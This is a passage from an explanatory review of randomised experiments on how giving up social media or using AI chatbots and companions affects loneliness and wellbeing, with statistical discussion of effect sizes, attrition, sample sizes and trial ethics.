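Some of the dispute is about mistakes. Zach Rausch and Jonathan Haidt, in After Babel's *The Fundamental Flaws of The Only Meta-Analysis of Social Media Reduction Experiments*, accused Ferguson of using wrong effect sizes and sample sizes and of choosing the wrong studies. Jané, in *Unjustifiable Methods and How I plan to fix this*, agreed that Ferguson had miscalculated effects and averaged measures of quite different things, but thought the critics' statistics were also poor. Jané recalculated the effects from scratch, keeping depression and anxiety separate.

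Ferguson's average also mixed breaks of very different lengths. Thrul, Devkota and colleagues (2025) reanalyzed the same data in *Social Media Reduction or Abstinence Interventions Are Providing Mental Health Benefits*. They removed seven studies that had not asked anyone to cut down and split the rest by duration. Breaks of less than a week made people worse off by 0.175 SD, while breaks of a week or longer made them better off by 0.156 SD. Averaging these opposite effects can produce a result close to zero.

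The reviews also cover different kinds of break, since some experiments ask people to give up social media completely and others set a limit, such as 30 minutes a day. In May and colleagues' review, limits reduced depression about twice as much as complete abstinence did, but with only ten trials the difference could easily be due to chance. *The effects of social media abstinence on affective well-being and life satisfaction* covered only complete abstinence and looked only at its effects on positive feelings, negative feelings and life satisfaction. It may have found a smaller benefit because abstinence is less effective than limits, or because breaks affect symptoms of depression more than life satisfaction. Its ten studies could also have missed an effect as small as the one in the 2020 experiment.

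Reviewers who find similar numbers can describe them differently. Burnell and colleagues call their 0.17 SD effect only weak support for restricting social media. The 2026 preprint reports a similar figure for anxiety and a slightly higher one for depression, but estimates that a short-term worldwide reduction in use could relieve 17.5% of cases of depressive symptoms. That estimate extrapolates far beyond the experiments, which mostly lasted one to three weeks and mostly involved people of college age.

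The preprint also required a control group with no restrictions, which excludes the 2020 experiment because its control group left for a week. The preprint's 35 studies had 7,160 participants, under a quarter of the number who completed the 2020 surveys. The small experiments probably exaggerate the benefit somewhat, since small trials with disappointing results are less likely to be published. Breaks of a few weeks seem to help a little on average, and the true effect is perhaps nearer to 0.06 SD than to 0.2 SD.

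### Demand effects

Someone who has given up Facebook for six weeks knows roughly what the researchers are interested in, and may well have heard that quitting is good for them. If this influences their answers, the result is called a demand effect. Most experiments make this worse by telling the control group to carry on as usual. *Does putting down your smartphone make you happier?* criticised that practice and gave the control group an alternative activity, so both groups were asked to change something.

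The 2020 experiment had its control group deactivate for a week, which is another partial answer to the problem. Participants still knew whether they had left for one week or six, and those who left for six earned $125 more, which may have improved some people's mood. Allcott and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that demand effects are usually limited, but accept that they can't rule them out. They could use Meta's records to confirm that people had stayed off Facebook, but had no comparable record of how people felt.

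### Who agrees to leave

About 6% of the people who saw the Facebook invitation clicked on it, and about 6% of those who clicked were willing to leave for the money, gave consent and finished the enrolment survey. After further losses, the main analysis included roughly one in 500 of the people invited on Facebook and about one in 170 of those invited on Instagram.

Allcott and colleagues gave more weight to participants from under-represented groups, so that the sample matched ordinary users in politics, education, race and how much they used Facebook. Weighting can't correct for unmeasured differences, and participants also differed from other users in their willingness to leave for $25 a week. People who depend on Facebook for most of their social life would presumably have asked for more, and leaving might have made them lonelier. People who badly wanted to quit may have been especially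 keen to join, and might have gained more than most.

The result is still a sound estimate for people like those who took part. It is weaker evidence about heavy users who would refuse any reasonable offer, and no direct evidence about children, since the experiment admitted only adults.

### Where the freed time goes

About a quarter of participants let the researchers track the apps on their phones. Those who left Facebook used it for 37 fewer minutes a day, but their total time on apps fell by only 9 minutes because they spent three-quarters of the freed time on other apps, including 4 more minutes on Instagram. Those who left Instagram used it for 20 fewer minutes a day, but their total time on their phones did not fall.

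Earlier experiments mostly relied on self-reports, and the 2018 participants described a bigger shift to life offline. Collis and Eggers (2022), in *Effects of restricting social media usage on wellbeing and performance*, found a pattern closer to the 2020 one. They limited half of a group of students to ten minutes a day on Facebook, Instagram and Snapchat, and tracked what all the students did on their devices. The restricted students moved to instant messaging, spent as much time on their devices as before, and showed no significant change in wellbeing.

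These results show that a deactivation experiment compares an app with whatever people do instead. The 2020 Instagram trial compared Instagram with a mixture of TikTok, YouTube, Snapchat, web browsing and other apps. People gained no extra time offline, so time with friends can't explain the trial's result. If Instagram and its substitutes all harmed people in the same way, the trial would find no harm from any of them.

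That is the right comparison for some purposes, since a ban on Instagram alone would cause much the same substitution. But measuring the effect of social media as a whole requires an experiment that restricts many apps at once. Allcott and Gentzkow (2025), in *Could a social media detox improve our well-being?*, think such an experiment might have found larger effects.

### Short breaks and withdrawal

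People who give up a habit may feel worse for a few days whether or not the habit was bad for them. Such withdrawal would explain why Thrul and colleagues found that breaks of less than a week were harmful and longer ones beneficial. It would also help explain why experiments on loneliness have conflicted. *Am I Happier Without You?* (Liu, Mohamad and colleagues, 2025) describes trials in which limiting use made people less lonely, and another in which complete abstinence made them lonelier. It also cites evidence that the bad effects of abstaining fade as people adjust.

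The evidence for withdrawal is suggestive at best. Thrul and colleagues compared different experiments with one another, and the short ones may have differed from the long ones in their participants or methods. Longer breaks were no better than short ones in the ten experiments on complete abstinence, which PsyPost's *Taking a break from social media does not improve mental health* describes as lasting from one day to nearly a month. Researchers can account for withdrawal by running an experiment for several weeks and repeatedly asking participants about their mood, so that a few bad days at the start show up as a dip and don't decide the result.

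Delayed effects are a harder problem, and waiting out the first week doesn't solve it. The 2020 trials, with five extra weeks of absence, were longer than any of the seven earlier experiments that Allcott and colleagues compared them with. Suppose that years of use had made someone lonelier, and that this loneliness faded by 20% every two weeks after they stopped, the invented rate in the earlier example. After five weeks, 57% of it would remain, so the experiment's estimate of the harm would be less than half the true size.

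If the damage fades slowly or not at all, a deactivation experiment will miss nearly all of it. A teenager who spent three years online when they might have been developing social skills will not learn to make friends by deleting an app for five weeks. Deactivation experiments measure the effects of stopping, which are the reverse of the effects of starting only if those effects can be undone during the experiment.

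### Leaving alone and leaving together

If an experiment pays scattered individuals to leave social media, its estimate of the effect of leaving includes the harm of losing touch with friends who stay. If everyone left together, friends might keep in touch some other way, so such an experiment may make social media look better for people than it is.

Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2023) measured this difference in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, in which more than 1,000 American college students put a price on four weeks without TikTok or Instagram. The students first said how much they would need to be paid to deactivate their own account while everyone else kept using theirs. They later said how much it would be worth to them if they and other students at their university all deactivated. To encourage honest answers, the researchers told the students that their choices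 could have real consequences.

| | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Average payment needed to leave alone | $59 | $47 |
| Average amount students would pay for everyone to leave | $28 | $10 |
| Users worse off because the service exists | 64% | 48% |

The first row shows that students valued both services highly by the usual economic measure. The second row shows that, on average, they would have paid to be rid of them. Bursztyn and colleagues call this a collective trap because each person is better off using the service as long as the others do, even though many would prefer that nobody used it. Fear of missing out seems to be one of the main reasons.

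These prices don't measure how anyone would have felt after four weeks without the service. Students may also have overestimated how much their friends would meet in person once the apps had gone, as the 2018 participants seem to have overestimated how much they would miss Facebook. But the gap between $59 to leave and $28 to have everyone leave is wide enough to matter when interpreting a trial of people who left one at a time. Allcott and Gentzkow accept that their results could have been different if everyone had quit together, and an experiment that assigns isolated individuals can't test this. Researchers would have to randomise whole schools or friendship groups, or find a place where a service arrived or disappeared for everyone at once.

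## Experiments that take chatbots away

Deactivation experiments should be easier to interpret for chatbots than for social media, because giving up ChatGPT doesn't cut anyone off from friends who keep using it. Otherwise, researchers can use almost the same design.

Dora Zhao, a doctoral student, led the main experiment of this kind from Stanford. Zhao told Dolan (2026), in an interview for *A two-week break from ChatGPT reduces loneliness and boosts in-person socializing*, that many researchers had already studied what happens when people start using AI. Her team wanted to study sustained use, and AI assistants were by then common enough to do this by taking them away.

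### Two weeks without AI assistants

For *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) recruited 625 ChatGPT users in the United States through Prolific, a website where people take paid surveys. To qualify, participants had to use ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day, have had an account for at least a month, use Chrome as their main browser and be willing to give up AI for $40 a week. Between May and July 2026, the researchers randomly assigned 306 participants to go without AI assistants for fourteen days and 319, the control group, to go without them for one day. The control group's break served the same purposes as the week off in the 2020 Facebook and Instagram trials.

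A Chrome extension blocked 36 AI services. It also checked each participant's list of recent ChatGPT conversations to detect messages sent from a phone. Participants filled in one survey before the break, four during it and a sixth two weeks after it ended, as well as 11 short daily questionnaires.

| Outcome | Effect of the two-week break (SD) | Distinguishable from chance? |
|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | −0.10 | Yes |
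| Social support | +0.10 | Yes |
| Frequency of in-person contact | +0.18 | Yes |
| Satisfaction with social contact | +0.14 | Not quite |
| Time spent socialising | +0.13 | Not quite |
| Time spent working | −0.05 | No |
| Loneliness two weeks after use resumed | −0.16 | Yes |

The break had no detectable effect on mood or general wellbeing. The paper's abstract lists time spent socialising as a significant gain, but the average difference between the groups was not statistically significant (p = 0.077). The evidence is clearer that the difference grew, by about 0.024 SD a day. It was still growing when the two-week break ended, so a longer break might have had a larger effect.

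Most participants did not treat ChatGPT as a friend. Productivity was the most frequent use for 84.4% of them, and only 3.2% of the collected conversations were about relationships or personal reflection. Zhao and colleagues suggest that assistants displace small exchanges, such as asking a relative for a recipe or a colleague for ideas. When asked how their social lives had changed, only 7.7% of those who had taken the long break mentioned turning to people for things they would otherwise have asked an AI. Another 42.3% reported little or no change.

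People who were socialising more, or enjoying it more, after one week tended to be less lonely after two. This fits the displacement explanation, but the link is only a correlation because the researchers randomised access to AI rather than socialising.

A much smaller study suggests why contact might recover slowly. In *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (2026), Oh, Lee and colleagues asked ten heavy users in South Korea to work for four days without language models. Asking other people for help felt like imposing on them. One participant feared being seen as a "finger prince", Korean slang for someone who bothers others with questions they could easily look up. Some asked anyway and found people more helpful than the software. With ten participants and no control group, the study can't measure an effect on loneliness. But people who have lost the habit of asking for help may well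 need more than a few days to recover it.

### Older accounts

The break reduced loneliness more among people who had used ChatGPT for longer (p = 0.021). This is the experiment's most direct evidence on delayed effects, since an effect that builds up over months should be larger in longer-term users. Daily time spent on AI made no detectable difference to the reduction (p = 0.965).

However, nobody randomised account age. People who signed up early may differ from later users in their jobs, their age or how readily they take up new technology, and any of these could change how a fortnight without AI affects them. The result for daily time is also limited because it relies on people's own estimates. Zhao and colleagues suggest that AI becomes more embedded in people's routines over time, and their result is a reason to test that idea with a larger sample.

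### Weaknesses of the experiment

The most worrying weakness is attrition. A fifth of the participants did not complete the survey at the end of the two weeks. Of those assigned to the long break, 85.9% completed it, compared with only 74.3% of the control group. Participants on the long break could earn an $80 bonus, while the control group could earn only $5.71, which may explain the difference.

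Suppose the people who left were alike in both groups, except for the extra 11.7% missing from the control group. To account for the whole effect, those extra people would have had to improve by about 0.7 SD more than the control participants who stayed (0.10 × 86 ÷ 11.7 ≈ 0.74), which is a lot in two weeks. But a difference half that size would still account for half the effect, and people whose social lives were improving could plausibly have been the ones who stopped answering surveys.

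Two other weaknesses probably made the effect look smaller. Of the participants who finished the long break, 81% had complied fully, and the main analysis compared everyone as assigned, whether or not they complied. The extension blocked websites only in Chrome, and the account check covered only ChatGPT, so someone who used Gemini or Claude on a phone would have gone undetected unless they admitted it.

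Zhao and colleagues also changed their main analysis. They had registered a plan to compare loneliness at the end of the fortnight, adjusting for each person's initial loneliness, but their main result comes from a model that uses all five surveys. They disclosed the change, and a version of the original analysis that corrected for dropouts gave estimates of similar size and direction. But an estimate based on one final survey will usually have a wider margin of error, and the main result's p-value of 0.028 is close enough to the conventional 0.05 threshold that a wider margin could make it non-significant.

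Participants knew whether they had given up AI for a day or a fortnight, so demand effects are possible, but people giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted would probably have reported better moods too. OpenAI funded the payments to participants through a grant. It had no role in the design or analysis, according to the paper, and the findings are not favorable to its product.

The follow-up result is harder to interpret. Two weeks after the break, people who had taken it reported using AI much less than the control group did. Among the 326 who shared their ChatGPT records, actual use did not differ clearly between the groups. Participants in the 2018 Facebook experiment showed a similar gap between reported and recorded use. If use had returned to normal, the lower loneliness must have come from something else. People may have kept up the contacts they had renewed, or the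 break may have changed how they saw themselves and so how they answered questions about both AI and loneliness.

The two figures, 0.10 and then 0.16 SD, are also too imprecise to show whether the benefit grew, stayed the same or shrank. The p-values imply plausible ranges of about 0.01 to 0.19 for the first and 0.03 to 0.30 for the second, which overlap heavily.

### How many people a trial needs

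A simple formula gives the number of people needed in each group for an 80% chance of detecting an effect of *d* standard deviations:

n = 15.7 ÷ d²

The 15.7 is 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)². An estimate has to be at least 1.96 standard errors from zero to pass the usual 5% threshold, and the true effect has to be another 0.84 standard errors further out for estimates to pass four times in five. The formula multiplies by 2 because both groups' averages contain error.

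Detecting an effect of 0.3 SD requires about 174 people per group. An effect a third that size, 0.10 SD, requires about 1,570, nine times as many, because the required sample size is inversely proportional to the square of the effect. An effect of 0.06 SD, the size of the Facebook effect on emotional state, requires about 4,360.

Zhao and colleagues planned for an effect of at least 0.3 SD and expected about 250 people per group to finish. A trial of that size would have only a one-in-five chance of detecting an effect of 0.10 SD. If it did detect the effect, it would overestimate it, because with 250 people per group only estimates of about 0.18 SD or more are statistically significant. Statisticians call this overestimation the winner's curse.

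The trial could nevertheless distinguish its effect of 0.10 SD from zero because it had five scores per person, whereas the formula assumes one. People who are lonelier than others one week mostly remain so the next, so adjusting for their first score removes much of the variation in later scores. If scores on different occasions correlate at ρ, this adjustment multiplies the required sample by 1 − ρ². With an illustrative correlation of 0.8, the required sample falls from 1,570 people per group to about 565. Averaging four later surveys, which smooths out good and bad days, reduces it to about 330, close to the 306 and 319 who began the trial.

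These gains reduce the winner's curse but don't remove it. Judging from the p-value, the estimate had to be at least 0.09 SD to be statistically significant, and it was 0.099 SD. If the true effect were 0.05 SD, about four in five trials like this one would have found no significant effect, and the rest would have estimated an effect nearly twice its true size or larger. The true effect could also be larger than 0.10 SD. The trial is reasonable evidence that two weeks without AI makes people like these less lonely, but its estimate of how much is unreliable.

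The null result for mood should be read with similar caution. Even with the same gains in precision from repeated surveys, the trial would have needed about 900 people per group to detect an effect as small as that of leaving Facebook. At the follow-up, the estimated improvement in emotional state was 0.076 SD, which was slightly larger than the improvement from leaving Facebook but not statistically distinguishable from zero.

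### When the chatbot is a companion

No published experiment seems to have randomly assigned people to give up an AI companion. In their study, Oh and colleagues deliberately left out emotional dependence, and few of Zhao and colleagues' participants mainly wanted company. Neither result is therefore much evidence about people who talk to the same Replika every night.

The first few weeks would probably be harder. In *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024), active Replika users felt closer to their companion than to their best human friend, and expected to mourn its loss more than that of any other technology. Only losing a pet ranked higher, according to *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), though users expected about as much disappointment as they would feel over losing other favourite products. These are predictions,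 and people often misjudge how they will feel. The users came from Reddit forums about Replika, so they were probably more attached than most.

Grief would also affect the measurements. One standard loneliness question is how often a person misses having company. Someone who has just lost access to a companion chatbot may answer "often" because they miss the chatbot. Their loneliness score would then rise even if they were seeing more of their friends, so a trial would need to measure human contact separately.

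The most attached users might never enter the trial. Forty dollars a week may be enough to persuade someone to give up a chatbot they use for writing emails, but perhaps not one they consider a partner. If researchers asked everyone before enrolment how lonely they were and how much they would need to be paid to give up the chatbot, they could at least see who would refuse a given payment.

Some participants would enrol and then go back to using chatbots. *Understanding Teen Overreliance on AI Companion Chatbots Through Self-Reported Reddit Narratives* (2025) describes teenagers who kept deleting and reinstalling Character.AI, one of them whenever they felt low. If bad moods drive people back, those who last the fortnight will be those who were feeling all right, and analysing only them would make quitting look easier than it is. Comparing participants by the group they were assigned to,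 whether or not they stayed off chatbots, avoids that error but dilutes the measured effect of quitting.

Users could also switch to another bot. *Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) found 79 apps on Google Play that people could use for companionship, each with at least a million downloads. That is more than twice the number of services Zhao and colleagues blocked, and people use many of these apps on phones, where a Chrome extension can't block them. A trial that blocked only Replika would partly compare Replika with its competitors, much as the 2020 trial compared Instagram with TikTok and other apps.

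If researchers managed to block everything, the result would depend on what people did instead. *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (2026) describes people who tried to quit chatbots. Some took up role-play with other people, and others wrote stories, drew or played games. A few put the time into friendships. A trial might find a large benefit for people who turned to friendships and none for those who switched from an AI character to a video game.

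### A removal test that gets the sign wrong

The invented example from the start shows how these experiments can go wrong even if everyone complies. After a year, the companion has added 0.24 SD to the user's loneliness and relieved 0.10 SD, a net increase of 0.14 SD. When use stops, the relief ends at once, while the added loneliness fades by 20% every two weeks. For simplicity, the table uses a constant +0.14 SD for people who keep the companion.

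| Weeks since removal | Companion removed (SD) | Companion kept (SD) | Apparent effect of removal (SD) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +0.24 | +0.14 | +0.10 |
| 2 | +0.19 | +0.14 | +0.05 |
| 4 | +0.15 | +0.14 | +0.01 |
| 6 | +0.12 | +0.14 | −0.02 |
| 12 | +0.06 | +0.14 | −0.08 |

After two weeks, the people who have lost their companion are about 0.05 SD lonelier than those who kept it. Researchers running a flawless trial of that length would conclude that the companion protects people from loneliness, even though a year of using it has made them lonelier. A larger sample would only increase their confidence in this mistaken conclusion.

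In this example, a longer experiment would correctly show that quitting the companion reduces loneliness. The two groups become equally lonely just before week five, or about a week earlier if the people who keep their companion go on getting lonelier at the old rate, and the benefit of quitting is clear by week twelve. Researchers would have to survey people several times, because a single survey at week four would show almost no difference between the groups, even though their loneliness was changing in opposite directions.

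A survey after people go back to the chatbot could also help. Suppose both groups have their companions again after the two-week break. Both now get the 0.10 SD of relief, so it cancels out of the comparison. Accumulated loneliness is +0.19 SD in the group that took the break and +0.24 SD in the other, so the break now correctly appears to have helped, by about 0.05 SD. This makes the follow-up in Zhao and colleagues' trial more useful than it might seem. If a chatbot provides some comfort while doing slow harm, the example predicts a larger benefit after use resumes than during the break, although the trial's two estimates are far too imprecise to show that this happened.

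Both remedies work only if the harm fades. If a year of using a companion has permanently ended some of a person's friendships, their accumulated loneliness stays at 0.24 SD. They will be lonelier without the companion than with it in both week two and week fifty, so researchers could not learn from a removal trial of any length that the person would have been better off never starting. To detect this harm, they would have to begin with people who have not yet used a companion.

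### The ethics of withdrawing a companion

Taking away a companion could put someone at risk, whereas taking away ChatGPT for two weeks mostly causes inconvenience. Do and colleagues studied Reddit posts around 19 occasions when companies changed or closed companion services, and found that expressions of anxiety, stress and suicidal thoughts rose immediately. An experiment should cause less distress, because participants would know the date in advance and know that the companion was coming back. But a trial that recruited thousands of companion users would almost certainly include some who rely on one to cope at night.

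Researchers can reduce the risk. Do and colleagues cite an experiment by Kim and colleagues in which warning people before ending an AI interaction reduced their sense of loss, particularly among those who were more attached. They also found larger immediate rises in loneliness where companies had offered users no help with the change, such as a way to save their conversations. In *Rip Moxie*, a study of a discontinued companion robot, Cagiltay, Jonas and colleagues (2026) observe that designers take far more care over how people bond with a robot than over how they part from it. Researchers running a trial could give participants time for a last conversation and guarantee that the companion's memory and personality will be the same after the break. The company would need to help, since an update during the break could change the companion's character.

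*"Death" of a Chatbot* (2026) favours endings that users initiate themselves, which is hard to reconcile with an experiment that assigns endings at random. One compromise is to recruit people who already want to stop and randomly assign them to get help either now or in three months. The result would apply only to people who want to quit, but they are also the people most likely to act on it.

Payment is another difficulty. Participants in Zhao and colleagues' study lost their $80 bonus if they broke their abstinence. That is reasonable for a work tool, but with a companion it would penalise people for seeking comfort when distressed. Researchers could instead pay for completed surveys, whether or not participants returned to the companion. More people would then return, so the trial would need a larger sample.

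The usual safeguards could also distort the findings. Excluding people with recent suicidal thoughts is reasonable, but it leaves out the users parents and regulators worry about most. Trials of risky treatments often have a committee that stops the trial if one group is doing badly. In the invented example, a committee would see after two weeks that the people without companions were lonelier, and might end the trial a few weeks before the benefit appeared. The committee would need to agree in advance on how much early distress to accept, and to monitor danger to individuals separately from average loneliness.

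### Is there a collective trap?

Bursztyn and colleagues found a collective trap among students using TikTok. Companions lack the obvious mechanism for such a trap, because a Replika is just as good to talk to if nobody else has one.

Ash, Capozza and Galletta (2026), in *Demand for Conversational AI*, argue that the trap may even work in reverse. They asked 1,989 Americans how interested they would be in AI for administrative help, studying, wellness, friendship or romance, while varying features such as price and privacy. Practical uses attracted the most interest and romance the least. Making a product free raised interest sharply, but less so for friendship and romance, perhaps because something other than price puts people off those uses. People also thought others were more interested than they said they were themselves, and this gap was wider for the less popular uses.

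Ash and colleagues attribute this pattern to stigma. Once they correct for it, the estimated value of a free romantic companion to its users becomes positive. By their account, social pressure keeps people away from companions they would privately like, the reverse of its effect on social media.

The inference assumes that people's guesses about others reveal their own hidden wishes. People may instead overestimate how many others want an AI girlfriend, perhaps because AI girlfriends are so often in the news. Like any measure based on what people want now, the measure of value also leaves out delayed harms that they don't foresee. But if stigma is holding demand down, companion use could grow quickly as the stigma fades, and the people who start later may differ from today's users, so a removal trial run now could be a poor guide to them.

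General-purpose assistants may create a more familiar kind of trap. Participants in Oh and colleagues' study felt they had to use language models because everyone else did, and one thought that anyone who refused would be the only person to lose out. If people in an office have stopped asking each other questions, one person giving up ChatGPT won't bring those conversations back. In that case, Zhao and colleagues' trial of scattered individuals would understate how much contact people would regain if they all stopped together. A cheap way to test for this would be to have users put separate prices on quitting alone and quitting together, as the TikTok study did, but nobody seems to have tried it with chatbot users.

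## Trials that assign people to use a chatbot

In an exposure trial, researchers randomly assign some people to start using a service or to use it more, and decide what the others do instead. This design could detect lasting harm that a removal trial would miss.

### Adding a chatbot and taking one away

Social media researchers could rarely run trials that assigned people to start using a platform. By the time they wanted to know whether Facebook made people lonely, most adults who wanted an account had one, and the rest were an unusual group. New users also needed friends on the site before it was much use to them. A chatbot, by contrast, is useful from the first message, and many people have not yet confided in one. Two-thirds of the British adults in Kirk and colleagues' main trial had not used AI for companionship or emotional support in the previous year. Researchers can also build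 or modify a chatbot to control traits such as its warmth, whereas outsiders had little control over Instagram's feed.

This opportunity may not last. As more people choose to confide in chatbots, more people in any control group will do so too, and the difference between the groups will shrink.

The effect of starting to use a chatbot can't be inferred by reversing the effect of giving one up. An exposure trial measures how the first weeks of use affect people who mostly hadn't sought out a companion, while a deactivation experiment measures how losing a chatbot affects people who chose it and built habits around it. In the invented example, starting to use the companion lowers loneliness by 0.08 SD after a month, and giving it up after a year also lowers loneliness by 0.08 SD twelve weeks later. Both results are correct because quitting doesn't simply undo the effect of starting. For the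 same reason, Zhao and colleagues' finding that established users became less lonely without AI assistants doesn't show that new users would become lonelier with them.

### Relief within minutes

The results most favourable to companions come from very short trials. De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues (2024), in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, asked people how lonely they felt before and after a single session. Some chatted with an AI companion, while others talked to a person, watched YouTube videos or did nothing. Chatting with the companion reduced loneliness about as much as talking to a person, and more than watching videos.

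Another of their experiments compared three chatbots in conversations that, according to Knowledge at Wharton, lasted 15 minutes. A nearly useless bot had no effect on loneliness, a helpful but unemotional one had a small effect, and a helpful, friendly and empathetic one had the largest. De Freitas and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to feeling heard, the sense that someone has listened to you with attention, empathy and respect.

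Researchers who ask people how lonely they are, give them a friendly chatbot and ask again straight afterwards risk demand effects. De Freitas and colleagues therefore ran a version in which they asked about loneliness only afterwards, and the results also favoured the companion. People underestimated how much the companion would help, so they were not simply reporting the relief they had expected, but they could still have guessed what the researchers hoped to find.

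In the longest of these experiments, people talked to the companion every day for a week. According to the 2024 working paper's summary, the companion consistently reduced loneliness over the week. The published version, *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (*Journal of Consumer Research*, 2026), more cautiously reports "momentary reductions in loneliness after use". A companion could bring relief on each of the seven days without making anyone less lonely on the eighth.

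### Relief that doesn't add up

In *Is a Random Human Peer Better than a Highly Supportive Chatbot*, Li and colleagues randomly assigned 296 first-semester university students to text another student, text a chatbot or write a one-sentence journal entry every day for two weeks. The trial measured both momentary and lasting changes. The researchers instructed the chatbot to listen actively, show empathy and be a supportive friend, 404 Media reports. Students in both texting groups sent eight to ten messages a day.

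Students felt less negative right after texting the bot, much as they did after texting a person. But at the end of the two weeks, only those who had texted another student were less lonely, and the chatbot group was as lonely as the journal group, according to UBC News' *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026). The bot expressed more empathy than the human partners, so receiving empathy was evidently not enough. Students were more likely to reciprocate with a person, and Ruo-Ning Li, one of the researchers, suggests that people also need the chance to give support.

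But the human partners had other advantages. PsyPost notes that each pair first met face to face and that about a third exchanged contact details, so the students were making a new acquaintance on campus as well as texting. Most of the students were not very lonely to begin with, so there was little loneliness for a chatbot to reduce.

*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, by Rose Guingrich and Michael Graziano, tested Replika, a commercial companion, for three weeks. Some of the 183 participants chatted with Replika for at least ten minutes a day, and the others played the *New York Times* word games, including Wordle. Participants did their task on an average of 6.6 days a week and sent in time-stamped screenshots to prove it, which is much better evidence of use than most trials have.

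Loneliness and social health did not differ significantly between the groups on any of the survey days. On days 7 and 14, the Replika group reported a stronger wish for company, support and someone to talk to, at about 1.95 on a five-point scale compared with about 1.5 in the games group. The difference had disappeared by day 21. Using Replika may have made people want company or notice that they lacked it. The difference may also have been due to chance, since the study compared the groups on so many scales and survey days.

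Only 155 people finished, too few to rule out a modest effect. By the sample-size formula used earlier, groups of about 78 give an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.45 SD, but only about a 10% chance of detecting one of 0.10 SD. If Li and colleagues' three groups were equal in size, they were only slightly larger. Neither trial can rule out an effect as large as the one Zhao and colleagues found.

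### A month of conversation

Three larger trials lasted about four weeks. In Fang and colleagues' trial of 981 people, neither the type of conversation nor the choice between text and voice had a significant effect on loneliness. But participants used ChatGPT for an average of only 5.3 minutes a day, and even the heaviest user averaged less than 28 minutes. The trial therefore provides little evidence about people who spend their evenings with an AI companion.

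Kirk and colleagues controlled the chatbot's personality more precisely. They used a steering vector, a pattern added to or subtracted from a model's internal calculations to strengthen or weaken a trait. Adding the vector made the open model Llama 3.1 more "relationship-seeking", meaning that it joked, claimed feelings and experiences, and showed an interest in getting closer to the user. Subtracting it made the model cold and formal. They created five versions, from coldest to warmest, and randomly assigned the 2,028 participants to talk to one of them for five to ten minutes every weekday. They also randomised whether people discussed personal matters or British politics, and whether the model could remember earlier conversations.

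At first, people rated the warm models 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth conversation, the gap had shrunk to 4 points, because people had tired of the warm models and grown to like the cold ones. Yet people with warm models were sadder when conversations ended, and this difference grew over the month. They also wished more strongly for AI companionship in the future. Kirk and colleagues describe this as wanting something more while liking it less, a pattern also found in addiction.

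Sadness at the end of conversations rose mainly in the last week, when participants were about to lose daily access to the model. They may have become more attached, or the coming loss of access may have made them notice an attachment they already had.

The warm models had no detectable effect on "social health", a score that combines answers about loneliness with answers about relatives and friends. Scores were an estimated 0.04 SD higher than with the cold models, with a plausible range from 0.02 lower to 0.10 higher. This is precise enough to rule out a large average difference in the combined score. But if warm models made people feel less lonely while reducing their contact with friends, the two changes could cancel out.

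*Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?* (Fréget, Reshef and Senik, 2026) reports the largest trial, which included 12,365 French participants according to *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment* (Osmonbekov, 2026). The researchers asked half of them to have at least one personal conversation a day with an AI tool of their choice for 28 days, while the other half carried on as usual. Those asked to use AI became lonelier, less satisfied with life and more depressed than the control group. They also ate more dinners alone and spent less time with friends and family in person, although on average they found the conversations pleasant.

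*Generative AI Use and Well-Being* (Fréget, Reshef and Senik, 2026), the plan written before the trial, set out opposing predictions. Talking to an AI might help people make sense of their feelings or encourage them to dwell on their problems, and it might help them look after their friendships or replace their friends. The results fit the more pessimistic predictions, but they don't prove that dwelling on problems was the cause, because the researchers never saw the conversations. Louis Fréget told Osmonbekov that an AI might in some cases reinforce grievances and leave someone slightly less inclined to call a friend or go out to dinner.

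The paper's abstract gives the direction of these effects but not their size, and even a tiny effect can be statistically significant in a trial this large. With about 6,200 people in each group, the trial had an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.05 SD, or about 0.03 SD if loneliness before and after the month correlated at 0.8. The increase in dinners eaten alone makes the result more persuasive because dinners are easier to count than loneliness is to rate, although participants still reported the dinners themselves.

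### Why the trials disagree

The trials compared different things, as the table shows.

| Trial | Chatbot | Comparison | Time of the main result | Loneliness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| De Freitas and colleagues | Companion chatbots | A person, videos or nothing | Straight after a session | Fell |
| Li and colleagues | Researchers' supportive bot | Another student or a journal | After two weeks | No fall with the bot |
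| Guingrich and Graziano | Replika | Word games | During and after three weeks | No clear difference |
| Fang and colleagues | ChatGPT | Other ways of using ChatGPT | After four weeks | No clear difference |
| Kirk and colleagues | Warm versions of Llama | Cold versions of Llama | After four weeks | No clear difference in combined score |
| Fréget and colleagues | Participants' own choice | Life as usual | After four weeks | Rose |

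When the trials measured outcomes explains most of the difference between De Freitas and colleagues' results and those of the other trials. Li and colleagues found that the same students felt relief straight after a chat but showed no benefit after two weeks, so a companion can help in the short term without making a difference weeks later.

The comparison groups matter just as much. Playing Wordle for ten minutes a day takes as much time as talking to Replika for ten minutes. If chatbots cause loneliness by taking up time, word games could cause just as much, and the trial would find no difference between the groups. Fang and colleagues and Kirk and colleagues had chatbots in every group, so any effect that all chatbots share would cancel out in their main comparisons. Only Fréget and colleagues compared a month of regular personal conversations with a chatbot to ordinary life, which is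 the comparison most relevant to someone deciding whether to start using one.

A control group that carries on with ordinary life also has a disadvantage. Participants in the French trial were asked both to use AI more and to spend time every day on their feelings, goals and worries. The second task might lower some people's mood even without a chatbot. In some support of this, Kirk and colleagues found that people who discussed personal matters with AI for a month ended with slightly worse emotional health (by 0.06 SD) than those who discussed politics. A fairer test of the technology would have a control group write about the same subjects for the same length of time. Li and colleagues' journal group came closest, but one sentence a day is much less writing than a conversation involves.

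Participants in the French trial also chose their own AI tool. This is closer to real life than using a researcher's bot, because the tool may already have information about them from earlier use and will still be available after the trial. But the result is an average over different products, so if one made people lonelier and another helped, the trial would not show which.

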